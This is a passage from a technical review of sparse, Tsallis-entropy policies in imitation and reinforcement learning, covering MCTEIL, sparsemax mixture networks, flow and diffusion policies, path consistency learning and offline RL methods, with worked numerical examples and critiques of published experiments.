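The number of good actions can change even within one task, since a driver who has started to pass on the left should not reconsider halfway. A sparsemax policy can choose at random in one state and commit to one action in the next with the same α, because its support depends on the action values in each state. The table gives made-up values for a driver with α = 0.5. The entries in each triple are for staying in lane, steering left and steering right, in that order.

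| State | Values | Sparsemax policy | Softmax policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | (1.0, 0.3, 0.3) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.670, 0.165, 0.165) |
| Behind a slow car | (0.4, 1.0, 1.0) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.131, 0.435, 0.435) |
| Already pulling out to the left | (0.4, 1.0, −1.0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.228, 0.758, 0.014) |
| Behind a slightly slow car | (0.9, 1.0, 0.8) | (0.333, 0.533, 0.133) | (0.329, 0.402, 0.269) |

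The support contains one action on the open road, two behind the slow car, one during the manoeuvre, and all three when the choice hardly matters. If pulling out takes five steps with the values in the third row, the softmax driver continues left at all five steps only 25% of the time. Halving the softmax coefficient raises this to 65%.

### The MCTEIL algorithm

MCTEIL relaxes the exact feature matching of the MCTE problem and avoids solving a sparse MDP for every candidate reward. Lee and colleagues first add a convex cost ψ(θ) on the reward's weights. They show that the problem then becomes

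min_π ψ*(E_π[φ] − E_{π_E}[φ]) − αW(π),

where ψ*, the convex conjugate of ψ, acts as a penalty for mismatched features. If ψ is zero, the penalty is zero for an exact match and infinite otherwise, which restores the MCTE problem. With one indicator feature per state-action pair and the cost that Ho and Ermon use for GAIL, the problem becomes

min_π max_D E_π[log D(s,a)] + E_{π_E}[log(1 − D(s,a))] − αW(π).

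This is GAIL's objective with causal Tsallis entropy in place of Shannon entropy. α had no effect on the policy under exact matching, but here a larger α lets the policy gain entropy by matching less closely.

After initialising the policy and the discriminator D, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy to collect new trajectories.
2. Update the discriminator as in GAIL, by gradient ascent on the sum of log D(s,a) over the learner's pairs and log(1 − D(s,a)) over the expert's.
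3. Update the policy with a reinforcement learning method, using GAIL's reward, −log D(s,a), plus the bonus αW(π).

In an earlier version of the paper, the third step of the pseudocode has the wrong sign. It uses log D as the reward, which would train the policy to be easy to tell apart from the expert. The published version corrects the sign.

Because the policy acts in the environment during training, it can enter states that the expert never visited and learn to recover from them. A policy trained only to copy recorded actions doesn't get this practice, but it can be trained without access to the environment.

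### A mixture with sparsemax weights

For continuous actions, MCTEIL uses a mixture density network. The network takes a state as input and outputs K Gaussians, each with a weight, a mean and a covariance matrix:

π(a|s) = Σ_i w_i(s) N(a; μ_i(s), Σ_i(s)).

To act, the agent picks a component according to the weights and draws an action from it. Most mixture density networks compute the weights with a softmax. Lee and colleagues use sparsemax instead and call the result a sparse mixture density network. K is then only an upper limit on the number of components used, so the network can use two behind a slow car and one on an open road.

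MCTEIL can give some mixture components zero weight, but its policy still gives every action positive density because a Gaussian density is positive everywhere. Between narrow components, that density can be negligible. Policies with bounded support exist for continuous actions, but MCTEIL does not use them.

A zero weight can also stall learning. If a component has zero weight in some state, the agent never draws an action from it there. The gradient for the component's mean is also zero, because it contains the factor w_i, and sparsemax passes no gradient to a score below the threshold. The component can regain weight only if updates to the other scores lower the threshold, or if updates from other states change the shared network.

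### The entropy of a mixture in closed form

In a continuous action space, the sum of squared probabilities becomes an integral. The Tsallis entropy in one state is

½ (1 − ∫ π(a|s)² da).

Substituting the mixture and multiplying out the square gives

∫ π(a|s)² da = Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j ∫ N(a; μ_i, Σ_i) N(a; μ_j, Σ_j) da.

Each integral on the right is the probability density that independent draws X and Y from components i and j coincide, which is the density of X − Y at zero. Since X − Y is Gaussian with mean μ_i − μ_j and covariance Σ_i + Σ_j, the integral equals N(μ_i; μ_j, Σ_i + Σ_j). Adding up over visited states gives

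W(π) = ½ Σ_s ρ(s) [1 − Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j N(μ_i; μ_j, Σ_i + Σ_j)].

Shannon entropy has no such formula for mixtures, because its integral contains the logarithm of a sum.

The formula rewards the policy for moving its components apart. Lee and colleagues describe the entropy as proportional to the distance between the means, but this is too strong. For two one-dimensional components with equal weights, σ = 0.5 and means a distance d apart, the entropy in one state is about

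0.5 − 0.141 (1 + e^{−d²}).

| Distance d | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.218 |
| 0.5 | 0.249 |
| 1 | 0.307 |
| 2 | 0.356 |
| 3 | 0.359 |

The entropy levels off once the components no longer overlap. Its slope is steepest at d ≈ 0.7 and falls to zero in both directions. The bonus therefore doesn't push apart two components with exactly the same mean, although any small difference between them starts to grow. Shannon entropy also levels off, after a gain of log 2.

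The policy can get the same bonus without finding a second mode, because a single Gaussian with σ = 1 has an entropy of 0.359, the same as two widely separated components with σ = 0.5. Only the discriminator discourages the policy from widening its components instead of separating them.

The size of the bonus also depends on the units and the number of action dimensions. For continuous actions, the entropy can be negative because a density can exceed 1. In eight dimensions, a component with σ = 0.5 in every direction has an entropy of 0.495, and splitting it into two distant halves adds less than 0.003. With σ = 0.1, the entropy is about −2,000, and the bonus mostly rewards widening the component. A value of α that works for one robot may therefore not work for another.

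### The multi-goal test

Lee and colleagues tested whether MCTEIL keeps several modes in an environment with four attractors and four repulsors. The agent, a point mass, gains reward as it approaches an attractor and loses reward as it approaches a repulsor. From the centre, several directions are equally good. The researchers trained an expert with their sparse MDP method and recorded 300 demonstrations from it. They ran each learning algorithm with seven random seeds, sampling 500 episodes per iteration.

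"Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning" compares its method, MCTEIL, with two others that can also represent several modes. Soft GAIL uses a mixture with softmax weights and a Shannon entropy bonus. InfoGAIL assigns latent codes to the demonstrations and conditions the policy on a code.

The three methods' returns rose similarly during training. An agent that always goes to the same attractor can score as well as one that visits all four, which makes return a weak test here, so the researchers also counted how many of the goals each policy reached. With the same number of mixture components, MCTEIL reached more goals than the other methods. By the end of training, it had learned all the modes, while soft GAIL and InfoGAIL had lost some. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends this kind of evaluation, which measures each strategy's success separately.

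The result supports the claim that MCTEIL can preserve several modes, at least in a small environment designed to have them. But the expert came from a sparse MDP, which is the model MCTEIL assumes. Demonstrations from humans, or from an expert trained with Shannon entropy, would have been a harder test.

### The MuJoCo test

The second test used four simulated robots in MuJoCo: HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Reacher and Ant. Lee and colleagues trained each expert on the true reward with trust region policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method, and recorded 50 demonstrations. They trained each method on 4, 11, 18 or 25 of these and repeated each run with three seeds. The baselines were soft GAIL, GAIL with a single Gaussian, and behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to the recorded actions. They scored each method by its average true return over 50 episodes.

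As the number of demonstrations grew, MCTEIL had the highest returns on HalfCheetah, Reacher and Ant, and roughly matched soft GAIL on Walker2d. On Reacher, behaviour cloning beat ordinary GAIL, and MCTEIL beat both at every number of demonstrations. MCTEIL and soft GAIL were consistently the top two methods, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the fact that mixtures explore better.

This experiment provides little evidence about multimodal demonstrations. Experts for such tasks usually have a single-Gaussian policy, and Lee and colleagues report no sign that theirs had several modes. They also used brute-force search to choose the number of mixture components for both MCTEIL and soft GAIL. This does not bias the comparison between those two methods, but the single-Gaussian methods had no equivalent setting to tune. If the search used the true return, it also relied on information that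 an imitation learner would not normally have. With only three seeds, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Which change helped?

MCTEIL differs from soft GAIL in three ways: it uses sparsemax weights instead of softmax weights, Tsallis entropy instead of Shannon entropy, and an exact formula for the entropy in each state instead of a sampled estimate. The experiments changed all three together, so they don't show that the zero weights produced by sparsemax caused the gain.

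The exact formula seems to explain at least part of the advantage. Lee and colleagues also tried estimating W by averaging ½(1 − π(a|s)) over the sampled actions. This estimate has the right expected value, but it performed poorly compared with the closed form. Soft GAIL uses the same kind of estimate for Shannon entropy, so part of its disadvantage may come from noise in the estimate. Lee and colleagues attribute the multi-goal result to the closed form, which directly penalises mixture components that collapse onto one another. The formula also holds for softmax weights, so testing a softmax mixture with the exact Tsallis bonus would easily isolate the effect of zero weights, but they do not report this experiment.

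No independent replication of MCTEIL seems to have been published. The closest later test is by Jeon and colleagues, who varied the index q but not the policy class. They trained single-Gaussian policies on four MuJoCo tasks, with 100 demonstrations, five runs and q = 1, 1.5 or 2. The learners matched the expert's return on three tasks at every value of q, but none matched it on Ant within two million steps.

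The policies still differed in how closely they matched the expert's action distributions. In most cases, q = 2 gave the closest match and q = 1 the poorest, under all three divergences they measured. Their explanation is that a larger q makes the objective more sensitive to errors in the mean and variance. These Gaussian policies never give an action zero density, so Tsallis entropy can improve imitation without sparsity.

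Jeon and colleagues also tested their method on 1,000 demonstrations from a stochastic expert that can move in eight directions and heads for one of three targets. With that much data, their adversarial training matched the expert's action distribution only about as well as behaviour cloning did.

### Diffusion and flow policies

Most recent robot-learning work on multimodal demonstrations uses diffusion or flow policies. A flow policy turns random noise into an action in several steps. During training, it mixes noise x₀ with a demonstrated action a,

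x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + ta,

and learns to predict the direction a − x₀ from x_t, t and the state. To act, it draws new noise and follows the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1. Noise from different regions can end at different actions, so the policy can have several modes without a fixed number of components. Diffusion policies similarly remove noise from a random action step by step. Both kinds learn directly from recorded actions, with no discriminator and no reward.

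No direct comparison between MCTEIL and a diffusion or flow policy seems to exist. Ordinary Gaussian mixtures now appear mainly as baselines. *Training Generalist Navigation Policies via Action Self-Distillation* (2026) includes one with five components, and *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) describes another built on a recurrent network. The survey *Physical AI* also covers latent variables, energy functions and methods that first sort actions into discrete clusters. According to the survey, the training objective for flow policies doesn't guarantee that they reproduce every demonstrated strategy.

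Mixtures have also come back into use inside flow policies. *Source-Lifted Flow Matching for Intervenable Multimodal Imitation* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the initial noise with a state-dependent mixture of Gaussians, so that a planner can choose a route by choosing a component. On an obstacle-avoidance benchmark, switching the component at a decision point changed the robot's final route in 91.1% of paired trials. The method's success rate there was 82.5%, against 79.8% for an ordinary flow policy, but it did slightly worse on a second benchmark, with 79.2% against 80.8%.

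Zhang and colleagues also gave every component a minimum share of the training signal, because components that the model hardly ever used trained badly. Sparsemax weights, by contrast, give an unused component no training signal. The minimum shares apply only during training, so a network could in principle train with them and still assign exact zeros when it acts.

### Do robot policies need several modes?

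Recent experiments cast doubt on how much multimodality matters for success on standard benchmarks. In *Much Ado About Noising* (2025), Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues compared flow policies with plain regression on 28 tasks, using the same network architectures for both. Flow policies had a clear advantage on only a few tasks, which demanded high precision. The researchers also sampled many actions from flow policies in states where several actions should be equally good, such as when a robot faces a T-shaped block along its axis of symmetry, and found that the samples formed a single cluster. Replacing the sampled action with the average of 64 samples lowered the success rate on the block task only from 97% to 95%, whereas averaging separate modes should have caused a much larger drop.

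When Pan and colleagues constructed data with two behaviours in the same state, regression did produce an action between the two, while the flow policy learned both. They suggest that ordinary robot data rarely contain such conflicts. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so a deterministic policy can go left after one image and right after a slightly different one.

In *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies*, Saied, Vernade and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two large pretrained flow policies, whose action distributions were close to a single Gaussian. Replacing the last layer of each with a Gaussian output lowered the average success rate over 50 household tasks from 58.2% to 57.6% for one and from 23.1% to 21.9% for the other. The Gaussian policy still moved objects in different orders on different runs, because small random differences early on led it into different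 states. They also cite a Gaussian-mixture policy that had only one active mode at about 70% of steps. A policy with variable support should capture roughly this behaviour.

Success rates may understate the value of several modes. A planner that samples many candidate actions and picks the best one gains little if they are all alike. *MARS Policy*, subtitled *Multimodality Only When It Matters*, aims to keep the variety while reducing the time needed to choose an action. In tests on real robots, it cut that time by 83% compared with a flow policy and also improved the success rate.

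The way researchers collect demonstrations can prevent any model from learning the expert's alternative actions. In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic expert with four equally likely modes and trained diffusion policies on 1,000 state-action pairs. When each state had one recorded action, the policy memorised that action and showed only one mode per state, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 hardly helped. When each of 10 states had 100 recorded actions, the policy divided its samples evenly among all four modes. With 100,000 pairs, one action per state was enough, because the policy could generalise from neighbouring states.

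Chew Chia and colleagues therefore propose returning to some of the visited states and asking the expert for several actions in each. In one state of a simulated truck-unloading task, ten samples from the resulting policy covered three of four possible grasps, while ten samples from the usual policy all approached the same one. The method works when a simulator can restore the state, or when the expert is a planner that can propose actions without carrying them out. It doesn't work with a human driver on a real road, who can't return to the same situation to demonstrate another action.

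## What sparsity costs in computation and learning

Letting a policy assign exactly zero probability to some actions adds little computation to solving an MDP with a finite set of actions and known transition probabilities. These zeros cause more trouble for methods that work with whole trajectories, improve the policy by gradient steps, or learn from actions that another policy chose.

### The cost of a sparse backup

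A backup computes a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. The soft backup adds up n exponentials, one for each action. The sparse backup sorts n scores to find the threshold, which takes roughly n log₂ n comparisons, or about 10,000 for 1,000 actions. A selection algorithm finds the largest scores without sorting the rest, in a number of steps proportional to n.

Computing the Q-values usually takes longer than turning them into either a soft or a sparse policy. If each of 1,000 actions can lead to any of 500 states, their Q-values take 500,000 multiplications. *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (Nachum, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) describes the sparse problem as only slightly more complicated to solve than the soft one. Value iteration also needs about the same number of rounds for both, because each round shrinks the error by a factor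 of γ.

Other indices can require more computation. Besides the exact methods for q = 2 and q = 1.5, solution formulas exist for q = 4/3 and q = 5/4, where the equation for τ is cubic and quartic, respectively, once the support is known. Most other indices require the numerical search for τ.

The search for τ is simple because the total probability falls as τ rises. In the entmax formula, the largest score confines τ to an interval shorter than 1, and halving that interval 30 times locates τ to within a billionth. Each halving requires computing a power for every action, so the search takes about 30 passes over the actions instead of one or two.

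### Path probabilities and the chain rule

The loss is greater for methods that work with whole paths. Shannon entropy obeys a chain rule. For a choice X followed by a choice Y,

H(X,Y) = H(X) + Σ_x p(x) H(Y|x),

so the entropy of the pair is the entropy of the first choice plus the average entropy of the second. Causal entropy adds up exactly these terms. In a deterministic problem without discounting, the soft MDP therefore maximises the average total reward plus α times the entropy of the distribution over paths. The solution is a softmax over paths,

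p(path) = exp(R(path)/α) / Z,

where R(path) is the total reward and Z, the partition function, is the sum of the exponentials over all paths. Two paths with the same total reward have the same probability, whatever alternatives the agent meets along the way.

Tsallis entropy combines differently. With q = 2 and k = 1/2, its definition gives

S(X,Y) = S(X) + Σ_x p(x)² S(Y|x).

The weights are now squared probabilities, so causal Tsallis entropy differs from the entropy of the whole path. For independent choices, the formula reduces to the rule that da Costa and Modenesi call pseudo-additivity.

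Suppose α = 1 and the agent chooses between two actions. Action A ends the episode with a reward of 1. Action B leads to a second choice, between rewards of 1 and 0.5.

| Path | Total reward | Softmax | Sparsemax in each state | Sparsemax over whole paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.384 | 0.469 | 0.5 |
| B, then 1 | 1 | 0.384 | 0.398 | 0.5 |
| B, then 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.233 | 0.133 | 0 |

In the state after B, sparsemax splits its probability 0.75 to 0.25, which gives that state a value of 1.0625. B is then worth 0.0625 more than A, so the agent takes B with probability 0.531. The path through B to a reward of 1 has probability 0.531 × 0.75 = 0.398, less than the 0.469 for A, although the two rewards are equal. In the soft model, the state after B has a value of 1.474, which raises the probability of B just enough to make the two paths equally likely.

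In the last column, applying sparsemax to the total rewards of the three paths restores the equality. But under this model the agent can no longer plan by backward induction, which computes the best choice in a state without using the probability of reaching that state. Because the weights are squared, an agent that reaches the second choice with probability p_B acts there as if the coefficient were αp_B instead of α. The best earlier and later choices therefore depend on each other.

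Kungurtsev and Russo (2026) encounter this difficulty in *Towards Tsallis Fully Probabilistic Design*, which uses a control framework where policies are chosen to bring the distribution of whole paths close to a target. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of distance, one backward pass through the stages solves the problem. With a Tsallis divergence, they need repeated backward passes, each holding some quantities fixed at their previous estimates. Their formula for splitting the divergence has the wrong sign under their own definitions, and it uses a product of two averages, a factorization that doesn't hold in general. Their reason for abandoning the single pass is still valid, because the extra term in the split doesn't vanish.

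Conversely, Lee and colleagues' causal Tsallis entropy preserves backward induction but not the formula for paths, which two groups of methods depend on.

One method for the soft model estimates the partition function Z from sampled paths. The log-likelihood of a demonstrated path is R/α − log Z, where R is the path's total reward, so a program can fit a reward without computing the value of any state. It can also compare two paths without knowing Z, because the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the difference in total reward. In the sparse model, a path's probability is a product of factors Q/α − τ, one for each state. Each threshold τ depends on the values of the alternative actions, so the program has to solve the sparse Bellman equations before it can compute the path's probability.

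The second group replaces V(s) with z(s) = exp(V(s)/α). In a deterministic, undiscounted problem, this turns the soft backup into

z(s) = Σ_a exp(r(s,a)/α) z(s′),

where s′ is the state that action a leads to, and z is 1 at the end of an episode. The equation is linear in z, so standard linear algebra can solve it for every state at once. In the example, z is e + e^0.5 ≈ 4.37 after B and e + 4.37 ≈ 7.09 at the start, whose logarithm gives a starting value of 1.96.

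No change of variables of this kind can make the sparse backup linear. If an invertible function f satisfied f(V) = Σ_a f(Q_a), changing any one Q_a would change V. But V stays the same when the value of an action below the threshold changes slightly.

This matters less with discounting or random transitions, because the soft model then has no simple path formula either, and the exponential substitution gives a linear equation only in special cases. It doesn't affect methods that already solve Bellman equations or train a policy by reinforcement learning.

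### Actions outside the support

Sparsity also makes it harder to improve a policy by following gradients, because raising the score of an action outside the support changes no probabilities until the score crosses the threshold. In a support of K actions, raising one action's score by a small amount δ raises its probability by δ(1 − 1/K) and lowers the probability of each other action in the support by δ/K.

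In the running example, the scores are (2, 1.6, 0.2) and the threshold is 1.3. If the third action turns out to be worth 10 instead of 0.1, the gradient of the policy's average value with respect to the third score is still zero, even if the algorithm has the exact new value. Under a softmax with the same scores, the third action has a probability of 0.09 and the gradient is about 0.74, so the algorithm starts to raise its probability at once. But the softmax gradient is proportional to the action's probability, so an action with a probability of one in a million gains probability very slowly even when it is good.

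The missing gradient affects only methods that differentiate through the policy. Q-learning updates an action's score directly, and the Fenchel–Young objective gives a gradient for every demonstrated action.

The sparse Q-learning of Lee and colleagues still has an exploration problem. The agent has to try an action to learn its value, and it may never try a good action whose estimated value starts too low.

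One remedy is to mix in random actions, but this is slow when there are many actions. If the agent picks an action uniformly at random 5% of the time, it tries each of 1,000 actions this way about once in 20,000 decisions. Another remedy is to start with value estimates that are too high, so that every action stays in the support until experience lowers its estimate. This is less reliable when rewards are noisy, because a few unlucky trials can push a good action's estimate below the threshold.

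### Path consistency learning

Sparse path consistency learning supplies a gradient for excluded actions and can also learn from actions chosen by another policy. Nachum and other colleagues had developed the method for the soft MDP in 2017. Since a softmax policy satisfies −α log π(a|s) = V(s) − Q(s,a), the equation

V(s) = r(s,a) − α log π(a|s) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

holds for every action in every state. Chaining it over several steps gives a condition on any recorded stretch of a trajectory, whoever chose the actions. The algorithm trains V and π to reduce the squared violation of this condition. In the soft MDP, any V and π that satisfy the equation everywhere are optimal.

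Nachum and colleagues derive the sparse counterpart:

V(s) = r(s,a) + α/2 − απ(a|s) + λ(s,a) − Λ(s) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) V(s′).

Here λ(s,a) is never negative and is zero for every action in the support, and Λ(s) lies between −α/2 and 0. The equation contains no logarithm, so it is defined for actions of probability zero.

A single network output f(s,a) keeps λ and π from both being positive. The policy is the positive part of f, and λ is the positive part of −f multiplied by another non-negative output. An excluded action has a negative f, so its λ still depends on f and the loss has a gradient with respect to f. If the action's reward is higher than the networks predicted, training can reduce the violation by lowering λ, which moves f up towards zero and brings the action closer to the support.

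The theoretical guarantee is weaker than in the soft case. A policy that satisfies the sparse equation is only guaranteed to come within α/(1−γ) of the sparse MDP's optimum. With γ = 0.9, that allows a loss of up to 10α.

This gap seems avoidable. At the optimum, Λ(s) equals −(α/2) Σ_a π(a|s)², but Nachum and colleagues use a separate network output for Λ that can take any value in its allowed range. In the running example, treated as a single decision, the same policy then allows any Λ from −0.25 to 0 and any V from 0.90 to 1.15, while the correct V is 1.045. This error doesn't change the policy in that state, but it misleads the agent about whether to go there. If we instead compute Λ from the policy's squared probabilities, the equation becomes the optimality condition from which the sparse Bellman equations were derived, and its only solution is the optimum.

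Nachum and colleagues compared the soft and sparse algorithms on five tasks in which an agent reads characters from a grid and writes an output, such as a reversed copy. A larger alphabet gives the agent more actions to choose from. The soft algorithm did better with small alphabets, but the sparse one overtook it as the alphabet grew. They argue that Shannon entropy encourages wider exploration, which is worthwhile when a large share of the actions is useful.

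They then divided each of HalfCheetah's six joint controls into three or five levels, which gives 729 or 15,625 combined actions. The sparse algorithm learned faster and reached a higher reward. In the soft policy, the average probability of the most likely action rarely exceeded 0.75. At a probability of 0.75, the agent takes a different action about 250 times in a 1,000-step episode.

These experiments used the best settings for each algorithm, with a separate search for α on each character task. So tuning did not remove the sparse model's advantage with many actions, unless the search missed good values for the soft model. The sparse policy still did worse on HalfCheetah than methods built for continuous actions. Nachum and colleagues attribute this mainly to the coarse division of the controls.

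### Continuous actions

A sparse policy can also work with continuous actions directly. A density p(a) then replaces the probabilities, and the derivation of sparsemax gives

p(a) = max((Q(a) − ν)/α, 0),

where ν is again the value below which actions get nothing. Suppose that Q falls off quadratically around a best action m, so Q(a) = −(c/2)(a − m)². The softmax policy is then a Gaussian with variance α/c. The sparse policy is a parabola cut off at zero,

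p(a) = (c/2α)(w² − (a − m)²) for |a − m| ≤ w, where w = (3α/2c)^(1/3).

When α and c are both 1, w is about 1.14, and the agent never takes an action farther than that from m.

Chen and Gu (2025), in *Exploratory Utility Maximization Problem with Tsallis Entropy*, find a similar policy in finance. Their agent decides what fraction of its wealth to hold in a risky stock, and its objective is quadratic in that fraction. The optimal density is Gaussian at index 1 and a semicircle at index 3, and the mean in both cases is the fraction that would be optimal without exploration. Chen and Gu solve only these two cases because they find the normalising term difficult in general. For a single decision with a quadratic Q, that term is a standard integral, and their general formula gives a parabola at index 2.

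The next table compares each optimal density with the Gaussian that has the same mean and variance.

| Index q | Optimal density for a quadratic Q | Probability that the matched Gaussian puts outside the support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gaussian | 0 |
| 1.5 | Squared parabola | 0.8% |
| 2 | Parabola | 2.5% |
| 3 | Semicircle | 4.6% |
| → ∞ | Uniform on an interval | 8.3% |

The last row differs from the discrete case, where the policy becomes greedy as q grows. Unlike a discrete probability, a density can exceed 1, and for large q the entropy term mainly penalises densities that do. The agent therefore spreads its actions evenly over an interval of length 1. The interval's physical width depends on whether the action is measured in metres or centimetres.

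A Gaussian policy therefore only approximates the sparse optimum, even when Q is quadratic. Zhu, Shah and colleagues (2024) point out in *q-Exponential Family For Policy Optimization* that several earlier methods derived a sparse target policy and then fitted a Gaussian to it, although they could have used the bounded density itself. The one-dimensional parabola is easy to sample, since the median of three uniform draws between m − w and m + w has exactly that density.

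*Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Wang and Nagai, 2025) shows that clipping a Gaussian's actions on HalfCheetah piled up probability at the limits of the allowed range. The clipped policy can choose extreme actions most of the time, whereas the parabola's density falls to zero at the edge of its support.

A learned Q-function is rarely quadratic, and when it isn't, the threshold ν depends on an integral over a region whose boundary is unknown. Softmax policies also involve an intractable integral, but it cancels in the ratio of two densities, exp((Q(a) − Q(a′))/α), and some sampling methods need only this ratio. The ratio of two sparse densities still contains ν, so those methods would still need to compute it.

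### Learning from recorded actions

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed data set, without further access to the environment. Many of its algorithms raise the log-probability of the better recorded actions. If the current policy gives a recorded action zero probability, that action's log-probability is −∞. Maximum likelihood fails for the same reason in the inverse problem, but here the rewards are known and only the policy's training fails.

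If the recorded actions are spread evenly over a range and a good sparse policy uses only a tenth of it, the policy gives zero probability to about 90% of the records. Zhu, Shah and colleagues report that discarding such records makes learning very slow or prevents it.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning via Tsallis Regularization*, by Zhu, Schlegel and colleagues (2024), puts the sparsity in the training weights instead of the policy. Its main algorithm, Tsallis advantage-weighted actor-critic, multiplies the log-probability of each recorded action by a weight that depends on the action's advantage, Q − V. At index 2 the weight is

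max(1 + (Q(s,a) − V(s))/α, 0),

where α is now the weight on a penalty for departing from a reference policy. An action whose value falls short of V by α or more has no influence. Ordinary advantage weighting uses an exponential, which would still give an action 1.5α below V a weight of 0.22. For indices without an exact policy formula, the method uses a first-order Taylor approximation.

On MuJoCo data sets, Tsallis advantage-weighted actor-critic was among the best of the methods compared. A companion algorithm that uses Tsallis entropy directly was less stable and was competitive only on expert data. The main algorithm uses an approximate policy with unbounded support, typically a Gaussian, so every log-probability is finite but no action gets exactly zero density. The main algorithm's results therefore support ignoring poor records but don't test a sparse policy.

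The experiments with q-exponential policies do test one. This family includes the parabola, the Gaussian and densities with heavier tails. Papers on the family use an index equal to 2 − q in this report's notation, so they call the parabola q = 0. In online learning on three classic control tasks, the parabola beat the Gaussian in 66% of task-algorithm combinations. On the offline MuJoCo data, it did so badly that Zhu, Shah and colleagues left it out of the comparison. They had replaced each recorded action outside the policy's support with the nearest of several actions sampled from the policy. In effect, this trains the policy on its own actions, and in high-dimensional action spaces few samples land near the boundary of the support.

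Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization gets around the undefined logarithms by training two policies. The "fat" one has a heavy-tailed density that is positive everywhere, and it learns from the recorded actions with the truncated advantage weights. The "thin" one is the parabola. It learns by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence

E_thin[log π_thin(a|s) − log π_fat(a|s)],

which averages over actions from the thin policy. Both densities are positive at those actions, so both logarithms are finite. The opposite divergence averages over actions from the fat policy and would be infinite. Before each update, the algorithm also copies the fat policy's mean to the thin one. Only the thin policy acts in the environment.

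Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated medical treatment, using 50 recorded trajectories of 24 steps and ten random seeds. The method scored higher than every baseline and chose doses within a narrow band, while most baselines spread their doses widely. The score is only indirect evidence of safety, because danger in the simulator means a cumulative dose above a threshold and is built into the reward. Limiting each dose does not necessarily limit the total, and a support centred on the wrong dose would exclude the right one.

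On nine MuJoCo data sets, the method matched or sometimes beat strong offline algorithms with Gaussian policies. But the heavy-tailed policy alone scored about as well as the full method, so sparsity did not seem to lower returns on these tasks, and it did not clearly raise them. The heavy tails mattered more, because replacing the heavy-tailed policy with a Gaussian squashed into the allowed range made the results significantly worse overall.

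Training the two policies for a million steps took around 15 hours, while three of the baselines took 6 to 8.5 hours. After training, choosing an action takes about as long as with a Gaussian policy.

### Carrying the remedies over to the inverse problem

Sparse path consistency learning, Tsallis advantage weighting and Fat-to-Thin all learn from known rewards. No published inverse method seems to use any of them. Recent work on the inverse problem still relies on the soft model. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) assumes every agent follows a softmax policy, which makes the problem equivalent to a standard economic model of choices over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a formula for all the rewards that produce a given policy, and the formula requires every action to have positive probability.

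*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first estimates the expert's policy by penalised maximum likelihood and then reconstructs a reward by least squares from the soft Bellman equation. The α log π(a|s) term in that equation again requires every action to have positive probability. A sparse version would use −αB(s,a) instead, where B is the slope of the causal Tsallis entropy. Because the expert's policy sets only an upper limit on the rewards of unused actions, the reconstruction would become a least-squares problem with inequality constraints, which standard software can solve.

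One existing version of adversarial training avoids the logarithm. Jeon and colleagues train a discriminator that compares a learned reward with a quantity t(s,a), computed from the learner's current policy. For Shannon entropy with α = 1, t is log π(a|s). If the learner gives an expert's action zero probability, t is −∞ and the discriminator outputs 1 regardless of the learned reward. For Tsallis entropy with index 2, t is −αB(s,a), which lies between −α and 0 when the actions are discrete, so the learned reward still affects the output. Their continuous-control experiments used Gaussian policies, so the zero-probability case never arose.

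The learner would still need to try the expert's actions before a high learned reward for them could help. The demonstrations can help because they record the actions missing from the policy and the states those actions led to. A Q-value learner could include these transitions in its updates, using the current learned reward. This would raise the estimates of demonstrated actions before the sparse policy samples them.
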